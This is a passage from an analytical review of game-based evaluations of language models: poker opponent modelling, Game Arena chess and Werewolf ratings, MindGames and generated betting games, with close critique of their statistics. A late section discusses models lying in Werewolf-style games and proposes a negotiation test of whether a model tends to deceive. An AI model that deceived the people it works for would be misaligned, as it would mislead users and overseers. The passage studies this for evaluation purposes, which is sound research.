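5. Calculate how much each response would lose to a perfect opponent, and play it only if that loss is within a fixed budget.

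The limit on expected losses holds even if the model of the opponent is wrong, because the last step examines the strategy itself. The limit does not protect against bad luck, and it requires a game small enough for an exact best response to be computed.

In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang set the budget at 0.15 chips per hand and tested the method against 24 flawed opponents. By the end of 800 hands, the method was gaining an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A player who knew each opponent's strategy would have gained 1.169. Alternating between a full best response and equilibrium play gained slightly more than the method did, at 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

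Half of the opponents, 12 in all, had many small faults instead of one or two large ones. In a longer test, the program gathered enough evidence to exploit only one of these 12 after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. The language models in the tests below had 10 to 100 hands to study the same opponents, unless they carried notes between sessions.

### Suspicion-Agent

In *Suspicion-Agent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to get a language model to model its opponents through prompting alone. They gave GPT-4 the rules of Leduc hold'em and a record of earlier hands, including the opponent's cards. They then asked it to describe the opponent's habits, estimate the probability of each card the opponent might hold, and predict the opponent's reply to each possible plan. In the fullest version, they also asked how the opponent would interpret GPT-4's play. Psychologists call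 reasoning about others' beliefs theory of mind.

Over 100 hands against each opponent, GPT-4 won 142 chips from NFSP, 45 from DQN and 24 from DMC, and lost 22 to the equilibrium program CFR+. NFSP, DQN and DMC are the same three types of self-taught program that Lin and colleagues later used. Against DMC, GPT-4 lost 72 chips when it did not reason about the opponent, lost 26 when it estimated the opponent's cards, and won 24 with the fullest prompts.

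A player wins or loses between 1 and 14 chips in each hand. If the standard deviation is about 4 chips, the 95% margin of error over 100 hands is about 78 chips, so only the win over NFSP is clear. Even the total improvement of 96 chips against DMC could be luck, because the margin for a difference between two matches is about 111 chips.

GPT-4's choice of actions is better evidence of adaptation. It raised least often against DQN, which never folded, and more often against CFR+, which did. This is a sensible adjustment because bluffing a player who never folds is pointless, although the opponents' styles also put GPT-4 in different situations. Guo and colleagues describe the extra raises against CFR+ as pressure on a cautious opponent, but an equilibrium player such as CFR+ does not fold often enough for extra bluffing to gain anything.

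### Seven models with notebooks

*Poker Arena*, released in June 2026, put seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands. Every player started each session with 1,000 chips. The blinds rose from 5 and 10 to 50 and 100, so the starting stack was worth ten big blinds by the last five hands.

The models have three layers of memory. The first contains the current hand, including the model's earlier reasoning. The second is a notebook of up to 16,000 characters that the model can rewrite after each hand. The third is a lifetime store that can carry notes into later sessions. The main contest was supposed to start every session with an empty notebook, but *Poker Arena* attributes one of Claude Opus 4.6's key plays in session 38 to a note built up over earlier sessions. This makes it unclear how much the models could remember.

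The prompt also lists how often each opponent has entered hands and raised before the flop during the session, and their ratio of bets and raises to calls. The software therefore does part of the opponent modelling, which leaves less for the notebooks to add.

The researchers scored nine traits from 0 to 1: bet sizing, bluffing, opponent reading, composure after losses, adaptability, prediction accuracy, strategic mixing, factual accuracy and awareness of position.

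### Telling a bluff from a mistake

A model that bets with a weak hand may be bluffing, or it may have misread its cards. To separate the two, the software first picks out every bet or raise made after the flop when the player had less than a 35% chance of winning. It estimates that chance by dealing out the remaining cards 1,000 times. GPT-5.4 mini then judges from the player's reasoning whether it knew the hand was weak.

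In one hand, Grok 4 held A♥ 8♣ on a flop of 2♦ T♦ 3♠. It recognised that the flop had not improved its hand, but bet there and again on the turn, and DeepSeek V3.1 folded K♣ J♣. This is clearly an intentional bluff by the test's definition, and it counts as a success even though DeepSeek had the weaker hand.

The bluffing score combines four quantities:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of bluffs that made every opponent fold | 40% |
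| Share of bluffs judged intentional | 25% |
| Share of bluffs made on favourable boards | 20% |
| Rate of calling with weak hands, relative to the rate of bluffing | 15% |

Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, 0.83, but this was based on only six bluffs, well below the researchers' minimum of 20 for a reliable score. Four of the six succeeded, all six were intentional and five came on favourable boards. Four successes out of six are consistent with a long-run success rate between 22% and 96%.

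The score also does not measure whether a model bluffs at the right frequency, which depends on the bet size, as Kuhn poker shows. Because the last quantity has the bluffing rate in its denominator, a model can raise its score by bluffing less often. Grok 4's bluffs made up 5.5% of its bets and raises after the flop. That may be reasonable with several opponents in a hand, but confirming it would require comparing Grok 4's play with a solver's in the same situations.

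### Models and rules as judges

Half of the opponent-reading score measures how much a model's actions vary with the opponents still in the hand. Actions can also vary because of position, the other players in the hand or chance, especially since the score includes opponents who appear in as few as 20 of the model's decisions.

For the other half, three language models rate up to 50 of the player's explanations. An explanation gets 0 if it does not mention an opponent, 1 if it refers to one only in general terms, and 2 if it names a specific habit and describes an adjustment to it. Grok 4 had the highest overall score here too, at 0.46. But the judges see only the explanation, the betting round and the action, so they cannot check whether the opponent really has the habit, and a specific but false claim can get full marks.

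Language models may also favour text written by models from their own family. *Poker Arena* draws its opponent-reading judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families and excludes the player's own family. This reduces favouritism but means different judges assess different players. The bluffing judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was also supposed to come from outside the players' families, but it belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, one of the players. The bluffing prompt also states that the hand is weak before asking whether the player knew this, which may encourage the judge to answer yes.

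Fixed rules avoid favouritism but can still be wrong. In one of the researchers' examples of hallucination, Kimi K2 held Q♥ J♥ on a board of 4♥ 2♥ 9♦ 6♥. Kimi correctly described its two hearts and the three on the board as a queen-high flush, and noted that an opponent with the A♥ or K♥ might have a higher one. The researchers describe the hand as an unfinished flush and count the A♥ and K♥ as invented cards. The factual-accuracy rule treats any card outside the player's hand and the board as a hallucination, so it penalises models for naming cards their opponents might hold.

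The strategic-mixing score has a similar flaw. It groups decisions by betting round and position but ignores the player's cards, so a player who always raised good hands and folded bad ones would appear to be mixing, even though an opponent could easily exploit such a predictable strategy.

### Chips and traits

The table gives each model's total winnings and its rank on the average of the nine traits. The standard error of the total is the standard deviation of the session results multiplied by the square root of 50. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is 715 × 7.07, or about 5,060 chips.

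| Model | Chips won | Standard error | Result in standard errors | Trait rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | 5,060 | +3.1 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | 3,220 | +1.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | 2,750 | −0.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | 3,570 | −0.3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | 2,650 | −0.8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Max | −2,785 | 2,780 | −1.0 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | 2,970 | −4.2 | 7 |

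Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss are clearly different from zero. Grok 4's gain is about one standard error, so luck could easily explain it. Claude finished 12,025 chips ahead of Grok 4, but the standard error of that difference, estimated from session-by-session results, is about 6,300. The lead is just under two standard errors, so Claude's first place is not quite certain. Claude won 3,475 of its chips in a single session.

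The trait ranking is no more reliable. Grok 4 averaged 0.61 and Claude 0.58, and their 95% intervals (0.53 to 0.70 and 0.49 to 0.66) overlap heavily. The results do not establish *Poker Arena*'s conclusion that leaderboards with a single score misrank the models, because the trait average is also a single score, and it gives equal weight to nine measures of very uneven quality.

### Whether notes help

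In a separate test of memory, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten sessions of ten hands with notes from an earlier tournament and ten without. The two conditions differed by an average of 43 chips per session for Claude, 115 for GPT-5.4 and 109 for Kimi. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.087, 0.120 and 0.099).

Even the direction of these differences is uncertain. According to the main text, notes helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two models, but the conditions are labelled the other way round in a table of the same results, which would reverse all three findings.

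In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) make the much stronger claim that memory is both necessary and sufficient for a model to develop something like theory of mind. They ran 20 sessions of up to 100 hands, each with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They varied whether the players could keep notes and whether they received poker advice, and ran five sessions for each of the four combinations.

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the notes on a six-level scale. Level 0 means no comment on an opponent, level 3 means a prediction such as "when he checks the turn, he is probably weak", and level 5 means a view of how the opponent sees the player. In sessions with notes, the highest level reached averaged about 3, while all ten sessions without notes scored 0.

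This result follows largely from the method. The ratings were based on note files, which Lin and Hou allowed only some players to create. The others might have thought about their opponents during a hand without leaving anything to rate. The same problem affects the finding that only players with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. Ordinary bluffs occurred in all four groups, in 14% to 25% of hands.

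Of the 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes, 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent actually differed from the others, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.50). More emphatic descriptions tended to be about more unusual players (a correlation of 0.36). Since all three players were the same model, there may have been few real differences to find.

Players with notes followed a chart of recommended opening hands 67% of the time, compared with 79% for players with advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret this as players departing from optimal play to exploit their opponents. But the chart recommends playing only 15% to 25% of hands, while they say the optimum with three players is 45% to 55%, so some departures from the chart may have been improvements. The experiment also could not show whether notes help players win chips, because players with notes never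 played against players without them.

### Training a model to take notes

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, measured the value of notes by their effect on the next game. Their system, MemoPilot, is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that writes notes of up to 512 tokens for a separate player model, which receives no training. MemoPilot analyses the latest game, updates a list of hypotheses about the opponent with the evidence for each, and writes instructions for the player, which does not see the analysis or the hypotheses.

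To train MemoPilot, Cai and colleagues ran 16 attempts at a time against the same opponent and, in hold'em, with the same cards. They rewarded notes that led to a better result in the next game than the average of the 16. The opponents were copies of Qwen2.5 given written strategies, such as playing passively until the turn and then raising aggressively. The tests used strategies that had not appeared in training.

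The table gives average results over five consecutive games with Qwen2.5 as the player. A game of rock-paper-scissors has six rounds, and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. A game of limit hold'em is one deal played from both seats, with the score in chips.

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
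| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes by MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The full record of earlier games lowered the rock-paper-scissors score almost to zero and barely improved the hold'em result, so a model given a history, as in Game Arena, may not benefit from it. Even knowing the opponent's strategy helped only a little. Some of the rock-paper-scissors opponents followed fixed rules that a player could beat in almost every round, but Qwen2.5 evidently had trouble working out the right moves from a description of those rules. MemoPilot's training favoured instructions that Qwen2.5 could carry out. Its notes also helped a much larger Qwen model, which scored 3.27 and 1.31 with them.

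The better results may come from MemoPilot reading its opponents well, or from notes containing advice that works against most opponents. A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. The player faced one opponent for five games and then either the same opponent or a new one for five more, while MemoPilot kept its notes throughout. In rock-paper-scissors, the average over the last five games was 5.22 against the same opponent but 2.56 against a new one, so the notes contained a lot of information specific to the opponent. In hold'em, the averages were 3.58 and 3.26, close enough for luck to explain the difference, so much of the benefit there probably came from general advice. The example that Cai and colleagues print fits this explanation, since its main instructions are to raise more often and not to fold to raises.

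MemoPilot's advantage shrank when opponents changed. In hold'em, its average fell from 2.03 to 1.21 when a new opponent arrived every two games, and to 1.25 when the opponent had its own notes, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues attribute this to MemoPilot waiting for repeated evidence before it updates its notes, which keeps one lucky hand from skewing them but makes it slow to detect a change in an opponent's strategy.

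## Game Arena chess and Werewolf: the same models in other games

If winning at poker reflects a general talent for strategy, the models that win at it should also win at other games. Game Arena allows a direct check because all ten of its poker models also played chess, where nothing is hidden, and eight played Werewolf, a conversation game in which some players have to lie about who they are.

### Chess without a list of legal moves

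At each turn, the model receives a prompt containing the position in a standard notation, the moves so far, and an instruction to give the strongest legal move. The prompt includes both the position and the move list because some models had trouble reading the notation but could follow the list. As in poker, the harness does not list the legal actions. If a model names an illegal move, it learns only that the move was illegal and gets up to three retries. If all three fail, it loses the game.

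Each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. *Game Arena* turns the results into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, as GameBench did, and counts a draw as half a win. On the usual Elo scale for chess, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game. The last column below comes from a variant with set openings.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rating with set openings |
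|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1217 to 1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 1205 to 1405 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928 to 1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849 to 1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701 to 868 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 556 to 725 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425 to 603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163 to 323 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124 to 277 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50 to 211 | 102 |
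| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro's expected score is about 86% against o3, 91% against GPT-5.2 and over 99% against Claude Opus 4.5. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is too small to tell which of the two is stronger.

These ratings only compare models within the pool. The researchers set the weakest model's rating to zero, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and Claude Opus 4.5's rating of 236 does not mean that it plays like a person rated 236.

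Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* allows a rough comparison with human ratings. Its August 2025 estimates were 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, which are 677 and 622 points above their ratings in the table. Adding similar amounts to Gemini 3 Pro's rating would put it between about 1950 and 2000, the level of a strong club player. This assumes that the 2025 estimates were sound and that o3 and Grok 4 each played at the same level both times. Conventional engines are still far stronger, and the leading engine championship requires an estimated rating of at least 3000.

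### Where the games are lost

To find out when the stronger models gained their advantage, the researchers used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every position. They converted its evaluations into estimated chances of winning, then averaged these across games at the same fraction of completion, so that long and short games could be compared. The models had roughly equal chances in the opening. In the middle of the game, the Gemini models' chances rose steadily, while those of DeepSeek and the Claude models fell.

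Illegal moves follow a similar pattern. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came early. A common error was leaving the king in check. *Game Arena* suggests that the models had memorised standard openings and became confused as positions grew more complex.

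The chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board. The paper reports retries but not how many games ended in forfeits, so it is unclear how much of the weaker models' lower ratings comes from illegal moves and how much from poor legal ones.

The researchers added the set openings because the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence when they chose for themselves. In the variant, each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, after each side's first move. The order stayed the same except that the two Gemini models swapped places, 10 points apart. This shows that the ranking does not depend on the Sicilian. The result is weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because popular openings are also the best covered in published games. Shuffling the pieces on the back rank would be a harder test of memorisation.

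### The August 2025 exhibition

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models. Each match had up to four games, and 2.5 points were enough to advance, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and then Grok 4, each 4–0. Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that Grok 4 had looked the strongest player until the last day, when it repeatedly lost its queen.

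The 4–0 final exaggerates the difference between o3 and Grok 4. Given the 291-point rating gap that Chessdom reported, o3 should score 84% against Grok 4 and, if no games were drawn, win all four about half the time. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said beforehand that the ranking would come from a separate contest in which every model played every other, with over a hundred matches per pair. Chessdom quotes the organisers as putting the number per pair at "40+".

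### Eight players, four roles

Game Arena's Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other's roles. The other six are the village team: a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. None of the six knows anyone else's role at the start. The game alternates between night and day.

At night:

1. The doctor chooses a player to protect, but may not choose themselves or the same player two nights running.
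2. The seer chooses a player and learns that player's role.
3. The werewolves vote on a victim, one after the other. If they disagree, nobody dies.

In the morning, the moderator announces any death and reveals the victim's role. The survivors speak in turn for up to two rounds, then vote one by one on whom to expel. The expelled player's role becomes public, but nobody leaves if the vote is tied. The village wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as remaining villagers.

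The prompt tells each model to put its team's victory above its own survival, since a villager's best move may be to sacrifice themselves to expose a werewolf. Each reply has a private part for reasoning and a public part for the message or vote.

The more familiar rules heavily favoured the village. The seer could reveal their role at once, and the doctor could then protect them every night. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats, the village won 73.4% of 500 games. Restrictions on the doctor, harmless ties and a rotating order of speaking and voting reduced the village's win rate to 56.7%. The designers balanced the rules around one model's play, so the game may be more lopsided for other models.

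When Gemini 3 Pro played against itself, the village won 56.7% of games and the werewolves 43.3%, so the two teams' results are not directly comparable. A model that wins half its games is doing better than this baseline as a werewolf but worse in the village. Over the contest's 31,472 games, luck in role assignment should largely even out, but a single win rate that combines both teams would still hide which roles a model plays well.

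### From win rates to an equilibrium rating

The rating method comes from Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), who designed it in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* to compare chatbots on users' prompts. An Elo rating reflects average performance, so it changes when one kind of prompt appears many times. Liu and colleagues showed this with 17 models and 500 prompts by adding copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After they added 250 copies, Gemini ranked well below first by Elo, but their method still ranked it first after 500.

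They treat evaluation itself as a game. One player chooses a prompt that separates the models, and two others each choose a model to answer it. Game Arena replaces the prompt with a Werewolf role:

1. Calculate each model's win rate in each role.
2. Set up a game with three imaginary players. One chooses a role, and two, A and B, each choose a model. A earns the win rate of A's model in that role minus that of B's model, and B earns the opposite. The role player earns the size of the difference. If A's model wins 50% as a werewolf and B's wins 35%, the role player earns 15 points by choosing werewolf. If both win 60% as villagers, choosing villager earns nothing.
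3. Allow for chance by replacing each difference with the probability that A's model would come out ahead in a random draw from the two models' estimated results.
4. Find a correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a referee draws a role and two models from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by choosing something else. Many such distributions may exist, so the method takes the one that spreads its weight most widely.
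5. Rate each model by its average advantage over the opponents and roles drawn from that distribution.

The researchers avoided a Nash equilibrium because it might settle on a single role, and the ranking would then depend on luck in that role's results. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the games to get margins of error.

The printed formula for step 3 uses the spread of single-game results, which does not shrink as more games are played. Under it, a model that wins 60% of its games in a role has only about a 56% chance of coming out ahead of one that wins 50%, however many games they have played. The opponents drawn in step 5 also tend to be strong. A rating of zero is therefore roughly the level of the best models, not the average, and most ratings are negative.

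| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 |
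| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 |

The Elo ratings, based on games in which one model won and the other lost, give the same order, as do two voting methods, so the order does not depend on the elaborate calculation. The Elo ratings also show that one player in eight has little influence on the result. When only one of the two wins, Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 mini about 70% of the time, while its chess rating implies a score of 99% against the same model.

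The method does not fully solve the problem seen in the poker scores, which depended on the pool of models. Its input is each model's win rate when playing with and against all the others, so adding several copies of GPT-5 mini would change those win rates before the equilibrium is calculated.

### Liars and detectives

Werewolves have to deceive, and the village has to detect deception, so results by role might show which of these a model does well. *Game Arena* reports that, in all four roles, both Gemini models made positive contributions and GPT-5 mini made strongly negative ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative results as the seer. In a separate team analysis, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team's results in every role.

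Gemini 3 Pro was therefore good at winning on both sides, but how it won is less clear, since a werewolf can win because its partner lies well or because the villagers turn on each other. The paper suggests that the two weak seers struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion, but they may also have investigated the wrong players.

More direct measures did not help distinguish the models. Precision in identifying roles was about 0.65 for every model, and voting success was close to 1. The researchers explain that players tend to agree on a target during the discussion, so a vote reflects the group's decision more than the voter's own belief. A model may vote against its own judgement to avoid standing out. Kelly reports that the Gemini models noticed contradictions between what players claimed and how they voted, but this is Google's description of its own models' play.

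Other Werewolf tests try to measure the two skills separately. *WOLF* examines individual statements as well as results. Over successive rounds, suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of the villagers and the doctor settled at around 44% to 46%. Longer conversations helped the players find the liars, although the players also falsely accused villagers.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether players think about motives by adding a Jester, who wins by being voted out. A player who acts suspiciously may then be the Jester rather than a werewolf, and voting the Jester out makes the Jester win. The Jester won 60% to 70% of games, and the werewolves never won more than 20%. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, although they knew that the Jester was not a werewolf. The test had only 60 games, divided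 among three older models, so the percentages are rough. Still, the errors suggest that the models did not reason carefully about what each player wants.

### Three games, three orders

The table ranks the eight models that played all three games.

| Model | Chess | Werewolf | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
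| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads at chess and Werewolf but loses chips at poker, where GPT-5.2 leads. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be clearly different from chance, so even the similarity between the chess and Werewolf rankings could be a coincidence. But sampling error doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop at poker, because its margin of error there is only about 4 bb/100.

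Chess requires a player to track the board accurately for dozens of moves, which the Claude models often failed to do. This weakness matters less in poker, because a hand has few decisions and the record lists the cards and bets plainly. A model can also fold too often before the flop, as Gemini 3 Pro did, and still calculate well at chess. Poker winnings are therefore a poor guide to general strategic skill, and chess ratings are an equally poor guide to poker.

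Some skills may still be common to many games. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* fits a small set of shared skills to about 38,000 matches among 57 models and human players in 30 games. It separates reliability (avoiding timeouts and repeated invalid moves) from the ability to win games that finish properly. Making the same separation in Game Arena would show whether the Claude models' low chess ratings come from poor strategy or poor record-keeping.

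Plomecka and colleagues combine newer models' results from ten games into one leaderboard that gives each game equal weight, and publish a profile of the skills each game requires. Their software schedules fewer matches between models whose order is already clear, which cut the number of games by about 62%. A combined ranking would place a model like Gemini 3 Pro near the top without showing that it loses at poker.

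### MindGames

The MindGames competition, held with the 2025 NeurIPS conference, tested complete agents, which could combine a language model with extra training, code and memory. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games of four kinds.

| Game | Players | What they do | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide troops among three battlefields | 8.5% |
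| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Talk, then privately cooperate or defect | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | Give one-word clues to help a teammate find hidden words | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Find the two mafia members, as in Werewolf | 50.3% |

The first three games formed one track and Secret Mafia the other. Each track had a division for open models with fewer than nine billion parameters and another with no limit.

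The team In2AI won both divisions of the three-game track with the same eight-billion-parameter model. In the unlimited division, it narrowly beat an agent built on GPT-5, with a rating of 38.0 to 37.1. The team trained its model by reinforcement learning against a range of other models, starting with a moderately strong one and adding frontier models later. The training software traced each result back to the actions that led to it and excluded actions whose effects were not observable. For example, it excluded a good Codenames clue if the teammate's reply was unreadable.

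Other teams improved their results by adding structure around a model. STARS, which came second in the small-model division, had its model write code to check clues and troop allocations before playing them. Phoebus, which is first in the results table for unlimited Secret Mafia, used one agent to estimate the players' roles and another to decide what to say and do. In the team's own tests, it won 70.0% of games, compared with 15.0% for a single agent with minimal instructions.

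Memory helped only models that had learned to use it. In RLGaming's tests on Secret Mafia, adding a record of players' statements and a list of deductions lowered the win rate from 25.0% to 16.7%. After training on more than 10,000 examples from a stronger model, the win rate with the same design was 45.0%. A second team also found that its small model did worse with memory.

Success in one game did not always carry over to another. Of the three leading small agents, In2AI's had the highest ratings in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, but RLGaming's was slightly ahead in Codenames. RLGaming also found that its trained agents had learned to counter particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and tended to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Training against a limited set of opponents had taught them to exploit those opponents, which is different from learning to work out a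 new opponent's strategy.

The Secret Mafia ranking is a poor measure of deception. The top small agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended because of an opponent's error. Those 61 games lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, so an agent could climb the ranking by following the rules while others broke them. The prisoner's dilemma games show no errors, partly because the software converted every invalid action into cooperation. The organisers recommend treating a ranking as a measure of robustness when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure occurs before the game reaches half its expected length.

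### Lying in a game and outside it

Several teams in the competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia members. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to training that rewards truthful answers. Yet the mafia won more often than the other roles. One team's agent won 88% to 96% of its test games as mafia across all the team's designs, while its win rate as a villager rose from 16% to 60% as the design improved. A high win rate as mafia can therefore reflect poor detection by the villagers rather than skilled lying. Game Arena's rules favour the village instead, so win rates as a liar cannot be compared across the two tests.

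Newer models appear to deceive more fluently. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated game related to Werewolf. He describes evil teams carrying out inventive secret schemes and improvising bluffs, and good teams reasoning together to expose them. He also saw limits in the models' long-term planning.

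Kelly argues that Werewolf is a safe place to study deception because nothing real depends on the outcome. That also limits what the results show. The prompt assigns the werewolf role and asks the model to win, and every player knows that some of the others are lying. A model that lies in these conditions is following instructions, so its lies are not evidence that it would mislead a user who expects the truth. A model that plays the werewolf badly might still mislead that user. Poker is even less like misleading a user, because a bluff makes no false statement.

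The games are better evidence of ability. A werewolf has to keep a false story consistent, remember who believes it and adjust when new facts come out, and a model would need the same skills to sustain a deception elsewhere. But the ratings compare models only with each other. Fooling GPT-5 mini for a few rounds does not show that a model could fool a person who can check documents or ask someone outside the conversation. The results may also understate the ability of a model that holds back in the game because it is reluctant to lie.

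In one respect, detecting lies is also easier in the game, because the villagers know that exactly two of the eight players are werewolves and learn the role of everyone who leaves. Someone reviewing ordinary conversations does not know whether anyone is lying, and if lies are rare, even a low rate of false accusations would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

A test of whether a model tends to deceive would have to avoid asking it to deceive. Testers could give the model a negotiation in which a false statement would give it an advantage, tell it to be honest in one version and not mention honesty in another, and compare its statements with the information it was given. The model's Werewolf rating could then serve as a rough measure of how well it might lie in cases where it does.

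## GENSTRAT: newly generated betting games

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about poker, chess and Werewolf, so they may play these games well partly from memory. A fixed set of games also can't distinguish between models that have mastered it, as the strongest models did with Nim in Rada and Lisý's tests. GENSTRAT, a system built by Shadarevian and colleagues, addresses both problems by generating new betting games on demand. The first version of the study appeared in May 2026, and a November revision added three newer models that were tested in September.

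### How much familiarity helps

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were standard positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. Another third were reached by playing ten random moves for each side. For the rest, the researchers put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

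The models played worse in less familiar positions. On the randomly arranged boards, models that did little or no reasoning before moving did no better than a program choosing legal moves at random. Illegal moves explain part of that drop, because an illegal move counts as heavily against a model as being checkmated. But illegal moves also became much more common on unfamiliar boards, although the rules are the same in every position. This suggests that the models had partly learned which moves are usual rather than which are legal.

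Familiarity mattered less in Rada and Lisý's disguised tic-tac-toe, perhaps because that game is small enough to work out from scratch.

In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) measured the effect of practice directly. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, uses an invented trading-card game. The game software is public, but the 30 cards in the test are secret, and the researchers can replace them if they leak. Fine-tuning a small model on 2,000 examples of play raised its win rate from 16% to 30%. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, because the software replaces unreadable replies with random moves.

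Language models can also invent the games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) built gg-bench by having OpenAI's o1 write rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, of which 126 passed their checks. They then tested seven models against programs that had learned each game by playing against themselves. The best model, o1 itself, won 36% of its matches. However, games invented by a model may not be very new. When GPT-4o wrote the games, only 10 out of 1,000 passed, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe.

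### Building and rejecting a game

GENSTRAT assembles each game from ready-made parts, such as dealing cards, betting, peeking at a card and swapping cards with the opponent. A random seed determines which parts the game includes and how they connect, so the same seed and settings always produce the same game. Each part has its own rule text, and the software joins these texts into a rulebook. A complexity setting controls how often the generator adds features such as branches and loops. At low complexity, the games resemble Kuhn poker.

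Random combinations often make poor games, so the software plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if any of the following is true:

- Players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the games that have a winner.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of games.
- More than 40% of the "if" conditions are almost always true or almost always false.
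- The rulebook contains a branch that can never happen.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then picked 50 games that differed as much as possible from each other.

A rulebook can be unclear even when the game's parts have been checked. In 34 of the 50 games, the text left out or misstated a detail, such as the point at which a player pays a hidden cost. The researchers also found a software bug that affected about 1% of matches. They corrected the rules and software and replayed the games most likely to be affected, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

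### The game from seed 4643

One of the harder games has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. The players, Alice and Bob, each start with 10 chips.

1. Each player antes 3 chips and receives three cards.
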